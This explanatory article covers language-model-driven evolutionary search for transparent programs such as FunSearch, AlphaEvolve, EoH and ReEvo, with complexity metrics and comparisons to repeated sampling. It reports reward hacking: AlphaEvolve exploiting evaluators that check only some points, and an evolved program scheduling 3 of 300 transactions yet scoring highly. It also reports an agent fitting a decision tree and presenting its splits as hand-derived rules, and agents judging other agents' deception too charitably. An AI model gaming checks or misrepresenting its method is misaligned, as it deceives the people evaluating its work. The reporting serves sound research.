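# Transparent classifiers and heuristics written by language models

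## What a transparent program is and how its quality is measured

A transparent program is a short piece of code that makes predictions or decisions without running a neural network. Programmers have always written such code by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also generated it with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a program, a computer scores it, and the model then tries to improve on the best programs so far.

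Here is a small example in Python, which sorts messages into spam and everything else:

```python
def is_spam(message):
    text = message.lower()
    if "free" in text and "http" in text:
        return True
    return text.count("!") > 3
```

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, a spam classifier might label a message as spam if it contains both the word "free" and a web link, or if it has more than three exclamation marks.

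The other standard example comes from packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go straight into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, describe a common approach: give every bin that has room a priority number, and put the item in the bin with the highest. One line is enough:

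```python
def priority(item, space): return item - space
```

Here `space` is the room left in the bin. The priority is zero when the item fills that room exactly and drops as more room is left over, so the item goes into the bin with the least room that can still hold it. This rule, called Best Fit, is decades old. It is a heuristic, a quick decision procedure for a hard problem that gives good answers but does not guarantee the best one.

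### Scoring a candidate

A search for better programs proposes programs, called candidates, and ranks and selects them by a score called fitness. The evaluator is the fixed code that runs each candidate and returns its score. For the spam function, fitness could be the share of labelled messages it classifies correctly. For the packing rule, it could be the number of bins used on a batch of sample problems, where fewer is better.

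Accuracy can be a misleading score when one class is rare. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) tested rules written by language models on a collection of text messages, 13.4% of which were spam. A function that always returns `False` would be right on 86.6% of those messages without catching any spam.

A program can also score well by luck. Suppose a search produces 1,000 spam classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, and the evaluator tests them all on 100 messages. There is an 86% chance that at least one gets 98 or more right. The search then selects the top scorer, whose accuracy on new messages is still 90%.

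Researchers therefore divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set during the search, to prompt the language model and score candidates, and the validation set to help choose among the finished candidates. They use the held-out set only to test the program after it has been written and chosen. Kumar and colleagues held out a fixed quarter of each dataset.

The distinction between validation and test data is sometimes unclear. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They ran the search three times on the odd-numbered games, took the top program from each run, and reported whichever did best on the even-numbered games, which they had kept for evaluation. Strictly speaking, this makes the even-numbered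 games validation data. Choosing the best of three programs leaves far less room for luck than choosing the best of thousands, so any inflation of the reported score is probably small.

### Running the program without the model

When the search ends, the language model has no further part to play. Classifying a message takes a few string operations on any computer, with no call to a model and the same answer every time. Anyone who has the code can try it on awkward cases, raise the limit from three exclamation marks to five, and rerun the evaluator to see what the change did. (The program also stays exactly as it was. If spammers drop the word "free", the first test stops catching them until someone edits it.)

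The language model may produce only part of the program. In the rock-paper-scissors study, each program has up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. The language model writes the code, and an ordinary optimiser then fits the numbers to the recorded games.

People sometimes have a reason not to want a language model to judge each case. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to design simple regular expressions (text-matching patterns) and used those to classify messages. They didn't have the agents classify the messages directly because METR had observed agents describing other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. A pattern can be biased too, but a colleague can look at it and see what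 it matches.

The more familiar approach is to train a neural network on the examples and explain it afterwards. The network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights that people can't read as rules, so the explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment people should build models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables of meaningful features, but makes a weaker claim for images, where deep networks have brought large gains. The argument about faithfulness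 follows almost from logic alone, but the claim about accuracy is empirical and has to be checked for each task.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found." They asked coding agents to work out if-then rules by studying examples. On a table of credit applicants, an agent running OpenAI's Sol model instead fitted a decision tree with a standard algorithm and copied the tree's splits out as if-then rules. The submitted program still had the requested form.

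### Readable, predictable, explained

The word "interpretable" covers several properties, and a program can have some without the others. The least demanding is that a person can read the code, meaning that the names make sense and each line is ordinary Python. A more demanding property is that a person can predict what the program will do with a given input. Herrmann and Pallez take this definition from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, which counts a method as interpretable when its users can work out, accurately and without much effort, what it will produce. A separate property is that a person can explain why the program works.

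The spam function is readable, and a person can predict its output for a given message in seconds. But a reader can't tell from the code why the threshold is more than three exclamation marks rather than more than two. The number might reflect how spammers write, or it might be an accident of the training messages.

Best Fit's choices are easy to predict, and its performance has been proven for some inputs. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 result by Bentley and colleagues for item sizes spread evenly between zero and a limit of at most half a bin. For these items, Best Fit with high probability wastes only a constant amount of space, however many items arrive.

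Short, readable code can also be very hard to predict. Herrmann and Pallez studied a packing rule, only a few lines long, produced by an evolutionary search that used a language model. The rule's behaviour depended on a threshold of about 20 units of leftover space. That number appears nowhere in the code, so they found it by running the rule and comparing its choices with those of a simpler one. They write that this work was no different from what a fully black-box algorithm would have required.

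Their verdict rests on a harder test than the definition they quote. They ask whether someone reading the code could have foreseen that the rule would beat Best Fit, which requires understanding why it works. A program can fail that test and still be good enough for an audit. A lawyer who wants to know whether a lending rule uses the applicant's age has to read the rule, and perhaps predict its decisions, but doesn't need to know why it is accurate.

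### Counting code

Testing any of these properties properly requires human readers, who are too slow for a search that produces thousands of candidate programs. Researchers instead measure the amount of code, which a computer can calculate.

Lines are the simplest thing to count. The spam function has five and the packing rule has one. Line counts depend on layout, so some researchers prefer to count tokens, where each name, number, keyword or symbol is one token. These are different from the tokens that language models read, which are chunks of text. The spam function has 33 tokens and the packing rule has 12. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) found that their complexity measures rose and fell together in code from such searches, and they relied mainly on token counts.

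Cyclomatic complexity measures branching and equals the number of decisions in the code plus one. According to the *Introduction to Code Metrics* for Radon, a tool that measures Python code, each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `and` and `or` adds one, and an `else` adds nothing. The spam function has one `if` and one `and`, so it scores 3. The packing rule has no decisions, so it scores 1, the minimum.

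Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, work on vocabulary. They divide code into operators, which are symbols that do something, such as `-` or `>`, and operands, the names and values that the operators act on. Let η₁ and η₂ be the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ their total numbers. Then:

- Volume: V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)
- Difficulty: D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)
- Effort: E = D × V

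Volume grows with the length of the code and the size of its vocabulary. Difficulty grows with the variety of operators and with how often the code repeats the same operands. Effort is an estimate of the work needed to write or understand the program, and Wang and colleagues used it as their measure of interpretability.

This example counts only the arithmetic in the packing rule, `item - space`. The expression has one operator and two operands, each used once. Its volume is 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.75, its difficulty is (1/2) × (2/2) = 0.5, and its effort is about 2.4.

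Now suppose that a search has added a term:

```python
def priority(item, space): return item - space - item / space
```

There are now three operators, two of them distinct, and four operands, two of them distinct. Volume is 7 × log₂ 4 = 14, difficulty is (2/2) × (4/2) = 2, and effort is 28, nearly twelve times as much as before. Yet for items of size 1 or more, the new rule always picks the same bin as the old one. Each extra unit of empty room lowers the score by a full point in the first part of the formula, and the new term never raises it by as much. Growth in size without a gain in fitness is called bloat. The example also shows that a rule can be easy to read but less easy to predict, since it takes a little algebra to see that the longer line is still Best Fit.

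An effort score means little unless the reader knows what was counted as an operator or operand, and only scores from the same tool are comparable. The effort of the original one-line rule rises from 2.4 to 244 if one also counts `def`, the function's name, the brackets, the comma, the colon and `return` as operators, and the names in the parameter list as operands.

*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) gives a sense of scale for Radon's figures. It covers 1,968 solutions to 164 small Python problems, written by two older OpenAI models. When GPT-4o answered in a single call, the median solution had five lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a Halstead effort of 26. Correct solutions to the same problem can differ greatly in size. To find the largest element of a list, some of Ashrafi's set-ups produced a two-line function that calls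 Python's built-in `max`, and others produced a ten-line loop.

None of these counts measures what the code means. Changing `item - space` to `space - item` leaves every measure the same, but the rule now picks the emptiest bin instead of the fullest. Renaming the two variables `a` and `b` also leaves the measures unchanged, although it removes the reader's best clue to what the function is for. The formulas don't account for the reader either. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of programmers finding their way around unfamiliar code, points out that complexity scores of this type stay the same as a programmer becomes familiar with the code.

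In experiments with programmers, the counts have predicted comprehension only modestly well. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes a study that compared 121 measures with signs of how well professional developers understood code. None captured understanding accurately, and a larger sample did not change the result. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports that Lavazza and colleagues predicted comprehension time from code measures with an average error of about 30%.

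Measures of code complexity are a poor guide to how easy a program is to follow, but they are better than nothing. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) summarises a study that found a medium correlation between programmers' cognitive load and both line counts and Halstead's measures, but no link between cyclomatic complexity and demand on any area of the brain. So if one program has a tenth of another's Halstead effort score under the same tool, it is probably easier to follow, but a 10% difference is very little evidence.

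### Ancestry

People were improving programs by scoring and changing them long before language models existed. In genetic programming, which John Koza was developing by 1990, a computer keeps the best-scoring programs in a population and makes new candidates by changing one program (mutation) or combining two or more (crossover). Repeating this process is called evolutionary search. The changes were random, and most random changes to code break it or achieve nothing. Herrmann and Pallez note that researchers usually had to confine the search to narrow families of operations that experts had defined in advance. A language model trained on large amounts of code and text can instead propose changes that at least make sense for the problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls such models "domain-knowledgeable" mutation operators. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use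 this approach, which *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes as an evolutionary outer loop with a language model supplying the variation.

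## How language models and evolutionary search write programs together

FunSearch is the simplest of these systems, and many later ones build on it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and apply it to the cap set problem, an open question in pure mathematics.

In this problem, a vector is a list of n numbers, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three add up to a multiple of three in every position. For n = 2, the nine possible vectors form a three-by-three grid, and no three points in a cap set can lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. The largest cap set there has four vectors, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors,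 far too many for a computer to check every combination of them.

### One round of FunSearch

A person first writes a program with one function left open. For cap sets it looks roughly like this:

```python
def evaluate(n):
    return len(solve(n))

def solve(n):
    # 1. Call priority() on every vector.
    # 2. Add the vector with the highest priority.
    # 3. Rule out vectors that would now break the cap set rule.
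    # 4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vectors are left.
    ...

def priority(vector, n):
    return 0.0
```

The language model rewrites only `priority`, and the rest of the program is a fixed skeleton. `solve` builds a valid cap set whatever `priority` returns, so a bad version of `priority` can produce a small set but not an invalid one. The starting version gives every vector the same priority, so in eight dimensions `solve` goes through the vectors in order and ends up with the 256 that contain no 2s.

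The prompt is unfinished code. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of `priority` and renames the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`. It then adds the first line of a third function, `priority_v2`, with no body. A model trained on code tends to continue the series, and FunSearch takes four continuations from each prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google coding model, without training it further. They believe Codey used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct code with an occasional interesting idea.

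The evaluator runs each candidate on several inputs, such as different values of n, and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. For cap sets, each run had 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch discards candidates that crash, run out of time or memory, return something invalid, or call an earlier version. The last rule stops `priority_v2` from just returning the answer from `priority_v1`.

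The surviving programs go into clusters. Two programs share a cluster if they have the same score on every input. To build the next prompt, FunSearch draws clusters at random, giving cluster i this probability:

- Probability: Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)
- Temperature: T = T₀ × (1 − (m mod N) / N)

Here sᵢ is the cluster's score and m is the number of programs collected so far. With the published settings, T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000, the temperature falls from 0.1 towards zero over 30,000 programs and then jumps back up. A lower temperature favours high-scoring clusters more strongly. At T = 0.1, a cluster that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that scores 1 higher is about 22,000 times as likely. FunSearch draws one program from each chosen cluster, with a preference for shorter code.

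Because cap set sizes are whole numbers, the best cluster supplies nearly every program when a run is scored on a single dimension, even at the highest temperature, so variety has to come from somewhere else.

FunSearch divides its programs among ten islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. Each prompt draws on programs from one island, and the new programs go back to that island. An island can get stuck when small changes to its programs no longer help, so every four hours FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

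### The cap set result

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. The results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

The winning `priority` function checks whether entries near the start of a vector match the corresponding entries near the end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to work out an explicit construction of the set as four groups of 128 vectors. Anyone can confirm the result by checking the 512 vectors, even without understanding the program.

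FunSearch also built "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. These raised the proven lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper limit was 2.756, so most of the gap remained.

Admissible sets were also where they tested the parts of the system. The target was a full set of 3,003 vectors, and the complete system reached it in two of five runs. With only one earlier program in the prompt it did so in one of five, and with a single island in none. Five runs are too few to separate two successes from one, or even from none. The comparison with older genetic programming is much clearer. The supplement describes a version that replaced the language model with random changes to the code, using a list of operations that the researchers had tuned by hand. It made more than 50 million programs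 and never came within 240 vectors of the target. (How much the evolution adds to plain repeated sampling is a separate question.)

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
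| Language model samples | millions | thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines |
| Scores | one | one or several |

The user puts special comments around the parts of the file that may change, and the rest of the file acts as the skeleton. Rewriting hundreds of lines for every candidate would be wasteful, so the model usually proposes edits. It quotes the exact lines to remove and writes their replacements. One answer can contain several edits in different parts of the file.

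In AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produces most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found some support for mixing models. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas were more varied.

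AlphaEvolve can also use much more computing time for scoring, up to about 100 hours per candidate. To avoid wasting that time on broken programs, it tests new programs on small, easy cases first, and only those that do well enough move on to harder ones.

The evaluator can return several scores, such as the number of bins a packing rule uses and how fast it runs. Novikov and colleagues report that extra scores often help even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity.

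The prompts are also longer, and can include earlier programs with their scores and outputs, user instructions, and even research papers. A small amount of context can matter a lot. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small examples of a geometric object and got results much worse than the best known. They then added the best known size to the prompt, without saying how to reach it, and AlphaEvolve eventually matched it.

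AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates by chosen features, such as length, and keeps the best of each type. A long program and a short one can therefore both stay in the archive even if one scores higher.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers, which uses 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the version for customers, who supply working code and the measures they want to improve.

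### Evolving an answer or a way to search for one

The program that led to the 48-multiplication method is an optimiser that searches for multiplication methods, and AlphaEvolve improved it. FunSearch's cap set program is more direct, since it ranks the vectors and the skeleton uses that ranking to build the set in one pass.

Georgiev and colleagues call the indirect approach "search mode" and used it for most of their problems. Each candidate search program is given the best solution found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best solution it can reach in that time. This approach is faster because a single slow call to a language model can produce a program that tries millions of solutions without further calls. Different programs also suit different stages, with broad searches working well early on and fine adjustments later.

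The drawback is that the programs are hard to interpret. This may not matter to a mathematician, who can study the final object without them, but it matters a great deal for a classifier or a packing rule, because people will keep using the program itself on new inputs.

A third approach, "generalizer mode", is closer to what a classifier needs. AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for any size of problem, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a construction that worked for every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check. Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised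 better when the prompt contained less data, for example only the best solutions to small cases.

### Variants of the loop

Evolution of Heuristics, or EoH, changes what the search stores. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, keep a short description in words alongside each program. The language model writes the description first and the code second. EoH also replaces FunSearch's single type of prompt with five, which ask the model to:

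- write something as different as possible from the parents
- find an idea the parents share and build something new on it
- improve one parent
- change one parent's numerical settings
- remove parts of one parent that aren't needed

With a population of 20, each prompt runs 20 times per generation and the best 20 programs survive. Twenty generations take 2,000 calls to the model, compared with about a million for FunSearch. Parent selection favors the best programs much less strongly than in FunSearch. A program of rank r is chosen with probability proportional to 1 / (r + 20), so the best program is less than twice as likely to become a parent as the worst.

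Liu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help on bin packing, with three runs of each version. With both words and code, the final rules used on average 0.66% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 2.57% with code alone and 2.13% when the prompts contained only words. The worst run with both (0.68%) beat the best run of either alternative (1.00%), which is fairly convincing for such a small test. But the model was GPT-3.5, which did not reason at length before answering. Newer models often plan in words anyway, so the benefit may be smaller now. EoH is still a common baseline, used for example in *MuEvo* (2026).

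ReEvo adds written advice. In the version that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReEvo*, describe, one language model writes code and another comments on it. Each round has five steps:

1. ReEvo picks pairs of working programs at random, but never two with the same score.
2. The commenting model compares the better and worse program in each pair and writes hints.
3. The coding model uses the hints to combine the pair into a new program.
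4. The commenting model condenses the hints from this round and earlier ones into a set of running notes.
5. The coding model uses those notes to revise the best program so far.

Ye and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on a route-planning problem with 100 stops. The full system's average route length was 8.40. It rose to 8.46 without the hints and to 8.61 without the running notes, but results without the notes varied by about 0.21. When the prompts hid what the problem was, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. These results at most suggest that written advice helps. ReEvo is meant for small searches of about 100 candidates, and Ye and colleagues warn that its advantage may disappear in much larger ones.

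Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, that keep its basic loop but change other parts of the system. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), for example, adjusts which language model gets the next request as the search goes on. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open system, based on islands. It did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. Because CodeEvolve's own developers ran the comparison and it covers only nine problems, it is weak evidence about which design is best in general.

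### Where the loop breaks

The most serious problem is that a program can earn a high score without doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their experiments with AlphaEvolve and call it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so the evaluator checked the condition at only some of them, and AlphaEvolve exploited this.

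For example, an evaluator that tests only whole numbers would accept the false claim that x² − x is never negative. The expression is zero or more at every whole number, but it is −0.25 at x = 0.5.

Researchers can close some loopholes in advance. FunSearch's cap set skeleton can only build valid sets, so a program cannot score well by producing an invalid one. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so that methods that were only approximately right would fail. In bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded rules that used the number of bins directly, because such rules could overfit to the size of the training problems.

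Classifiers are harder to protect against memorization. A spam filter could score perfectly on its training messages by listing them word for word, and no skeleton completely prevents this. Testing on held-out messages would reveal the problem, but only after the search had wasted computation on it.

Broken code is a smaller problem, since an evaluator can detect most of it by running it, but it still wastes a call to the model and some computing time. A fixed skeleton makes broken code less likely because the model has less code to write.

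A language model often returns an old program with new variable names or an extra term that changes nothing, and these near-duplicates are harder to spot than exact copies. FunSearch limits their effect by grouping programs with the same scores into clusters. Fifty copies of one program share a cluster, so together they get no more chances of being selected than a single copy would. Clustering can also hide real variety, because two programs built on different ideas share a cluster if their scores match.

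The approach depends on a score that is quick to compute. If each candidate took 20 minutes to score, a million of them would take one processor 38 years, while ReEvo's 100 would take less than a day and a half. The approach is mostly impractical for tasks that need a laboratory experiment or a person's judgement for every candidate.

The score also has to reward partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say theorem proving is a poor fit for FunSearch because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. Sometimes a better score fixes this. Georgiev and colleagues studied the problem of arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious one, a count of touching pairs, which doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without meeting.

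Designing a good scoring function can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes people spending many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. They recognised many of the requirements only after seeing the early results.

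## How much the evolutionary search adds to repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to evolution is repeated sampling: ask the language model for many independent programs, score them all and keep the best. If each sample has probability p of being good enough, the chance that at least one of n samples succeeds is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Getting to 95% takes 299 samples.

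Evolution should do better than repeated sampling when good programs have to be built up in steps. Suppose a good packing rule needs three separate ideas, and each appears independently in one sample out of 100. Only about one sample in a million contains all three. A search that keeps each idea it finds needs about 100 samples per idea, or 300 in total. This works only if partial progress raises the score. If one sample in 100 already contains the whole solution, evolution adds little, and its longer prompts make every attempt use more compute.

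### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first is independent sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, writes programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs and their scores, picked at random from the programs in the previous batch that ran without errors. The method therefore doesn't favour better programs until it chooses the final winner. After ten batches, it starts again from scratch.

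The comparison used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The goal in each is to find an object, such as a set of points, that makes some number as large or as small as possible. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, with the same prompt, which contained almost no expert knowledge.

| Problem | Goal | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
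|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
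| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve twice and lost five times, while sequential sampling beat it four times and lost three. ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines on the second autocorrelation inequality, Erdős minimum overlap and circle packing, but only the first margin was large.

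The experiment shows that an evolutionary system with tens of settings had no clear advantage over a sampling method with three, but not that independent sampling is better than evolution. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for the evolutionary system, because they can run many programs in parallel.

The main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, and a single run can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, EvoX ranked last by the average result of a single run but first by the best of 40 runs.

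Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contest tasks that require heuristics. These tasks are closer to bin packing than the mathematical problems are. Each method wrote 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have wasted attempts by editing files instead of rewriting them, or followed a poor early idea for too long. Fifty programs is a short run for an evolutionary search, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs.

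Sequential sampling, which uses feedback, matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE on six of ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling did so on only two. Programs almost never ran on the first attempt, so both sampling baselines needed an extra step in which the model fixed its own errors.

### Hints and problem statements

Differences between search systems can come from what people put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice such as placing circles at the corners of the square. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

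The same hints made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues think the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes, so they do little for a method that makes different ones. These experiments are small, but they make comparisons between systems with different prompts hard to trust.

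Changing the problem statement had a larger effect. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with four coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The search systems could not have made this change themselves, because the evaluator accepted only four coefficients.

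### Lucky scores

Luck can decide which program wins a real search, just as it did with the 1,000 equally accurate spam classifiers in the earlier example. Gideoni and colleagues demonstrated this with agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. (A scaffold isn't a transparent program, since a neural network still does the answering, but luck affects its selection in the same way.)

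Each scaffold answered the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition three times, for a total of 90 answers. If 50 scaffolds each had a true accuracy of 40% and all answers were independent, the highest score among them would average about 52%.

The real results were similar. The winning scaffolds were more than 10% less accurate on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Simple majority votes, which no search had selected, fell by only about 5%, so harder questions explain part of the drop. But the winners' scores also fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten more times on the 2024 questions, so their first scores must have been partly luck. After this retest, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

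Their remedy is to test every candidate briefly and then retest the top 20% more thoroughly. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

A spam rule gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it on the same messages doesn't change its score. But a rule can still score well by luck, depending on which messages the evaluator contains. The equivalent of rerunning is to rescore the leading candidates on fresh messages.

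### The price of a candidate

Researchers usually compare methods after the same number of candidates, but evolved candidates use more tokens than independent samples. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be changed and often several others, while a prompt for independent sampling contains only the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 recorded runs with GPT-5 mini, covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

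When Oved and colleagues gave evolutionary search and repeated sampling the same number of tokens, evolutionary search's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where it was slightly behind. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible.

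They also reran the winning programs to check for cheating. On a task about ordering database transactions, one evolved program had scored five times as high as the best independent sample. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator had accepted the result. With such programs excluded, evolutionary search's lead over repeated sampling on that task fell to between 2 and 4%.

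A lead of 5% can still matter. On circle packing, evolution led repeated sampling by 1 to 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve beat the previous record by about 0.07%. The comparison covered only about the first fifth of each evolutionary system's recorded work, because the independent samples ran out. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its lead at larger budgets is probably bigger than these figures.

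### Where building on earlier programs pays

Programs for the Heilbronn problem do seem to improve step by step. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling was also the weakest method on this problem, and sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve. Seeing earlier programs helped, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate way of choosing them gave no further benefit.

With older models, building on earlier programs mattered more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, tested nine models on four problems: two types of bin packing, route planning, and the admissible sets from the FunSearch work. Their simplest search shows the model the best program so far, asks for another, and keeps whichever is better. With GPT-3.5, 500 rounds of this gave better results than up to 100,000 independent samples. (They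 compared the search with a top slice of the samples, and a user would keep only the single best, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.)

More samples barely improved the best program. After 10,000 samples from each model, the best programs from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were no closer to the best known results than those from much smaller models. The simple search was competitive with FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo on every problem except one type of bin packing. So even in 2024, there was much stronger evidence for building on earlier programs than for islands, written advice or large populations.

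Better models probably explain part of the change since then, but the tasks differ too. In the mathematical problems, each program could run for up to five minutes and try many solutions itself. A single good sample could therefore make much of the gradual improvement that would otherwise require evolution. A packing rule or spam filter has to answer immediately, so the results for mathematics may understate how much evolution helps with transparent programs.

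*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) is closer to that case. It describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 candidates per run from Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution kept improving, but plain prompting gained little after the first few samples. Both methods had the same number of candidates, but evolution may have used more tokens.

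Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, separated the effect of revising a program from the effect of keeping an archive. They gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, about four dollars' worth, on each of 40 ALE-Bench problems:

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
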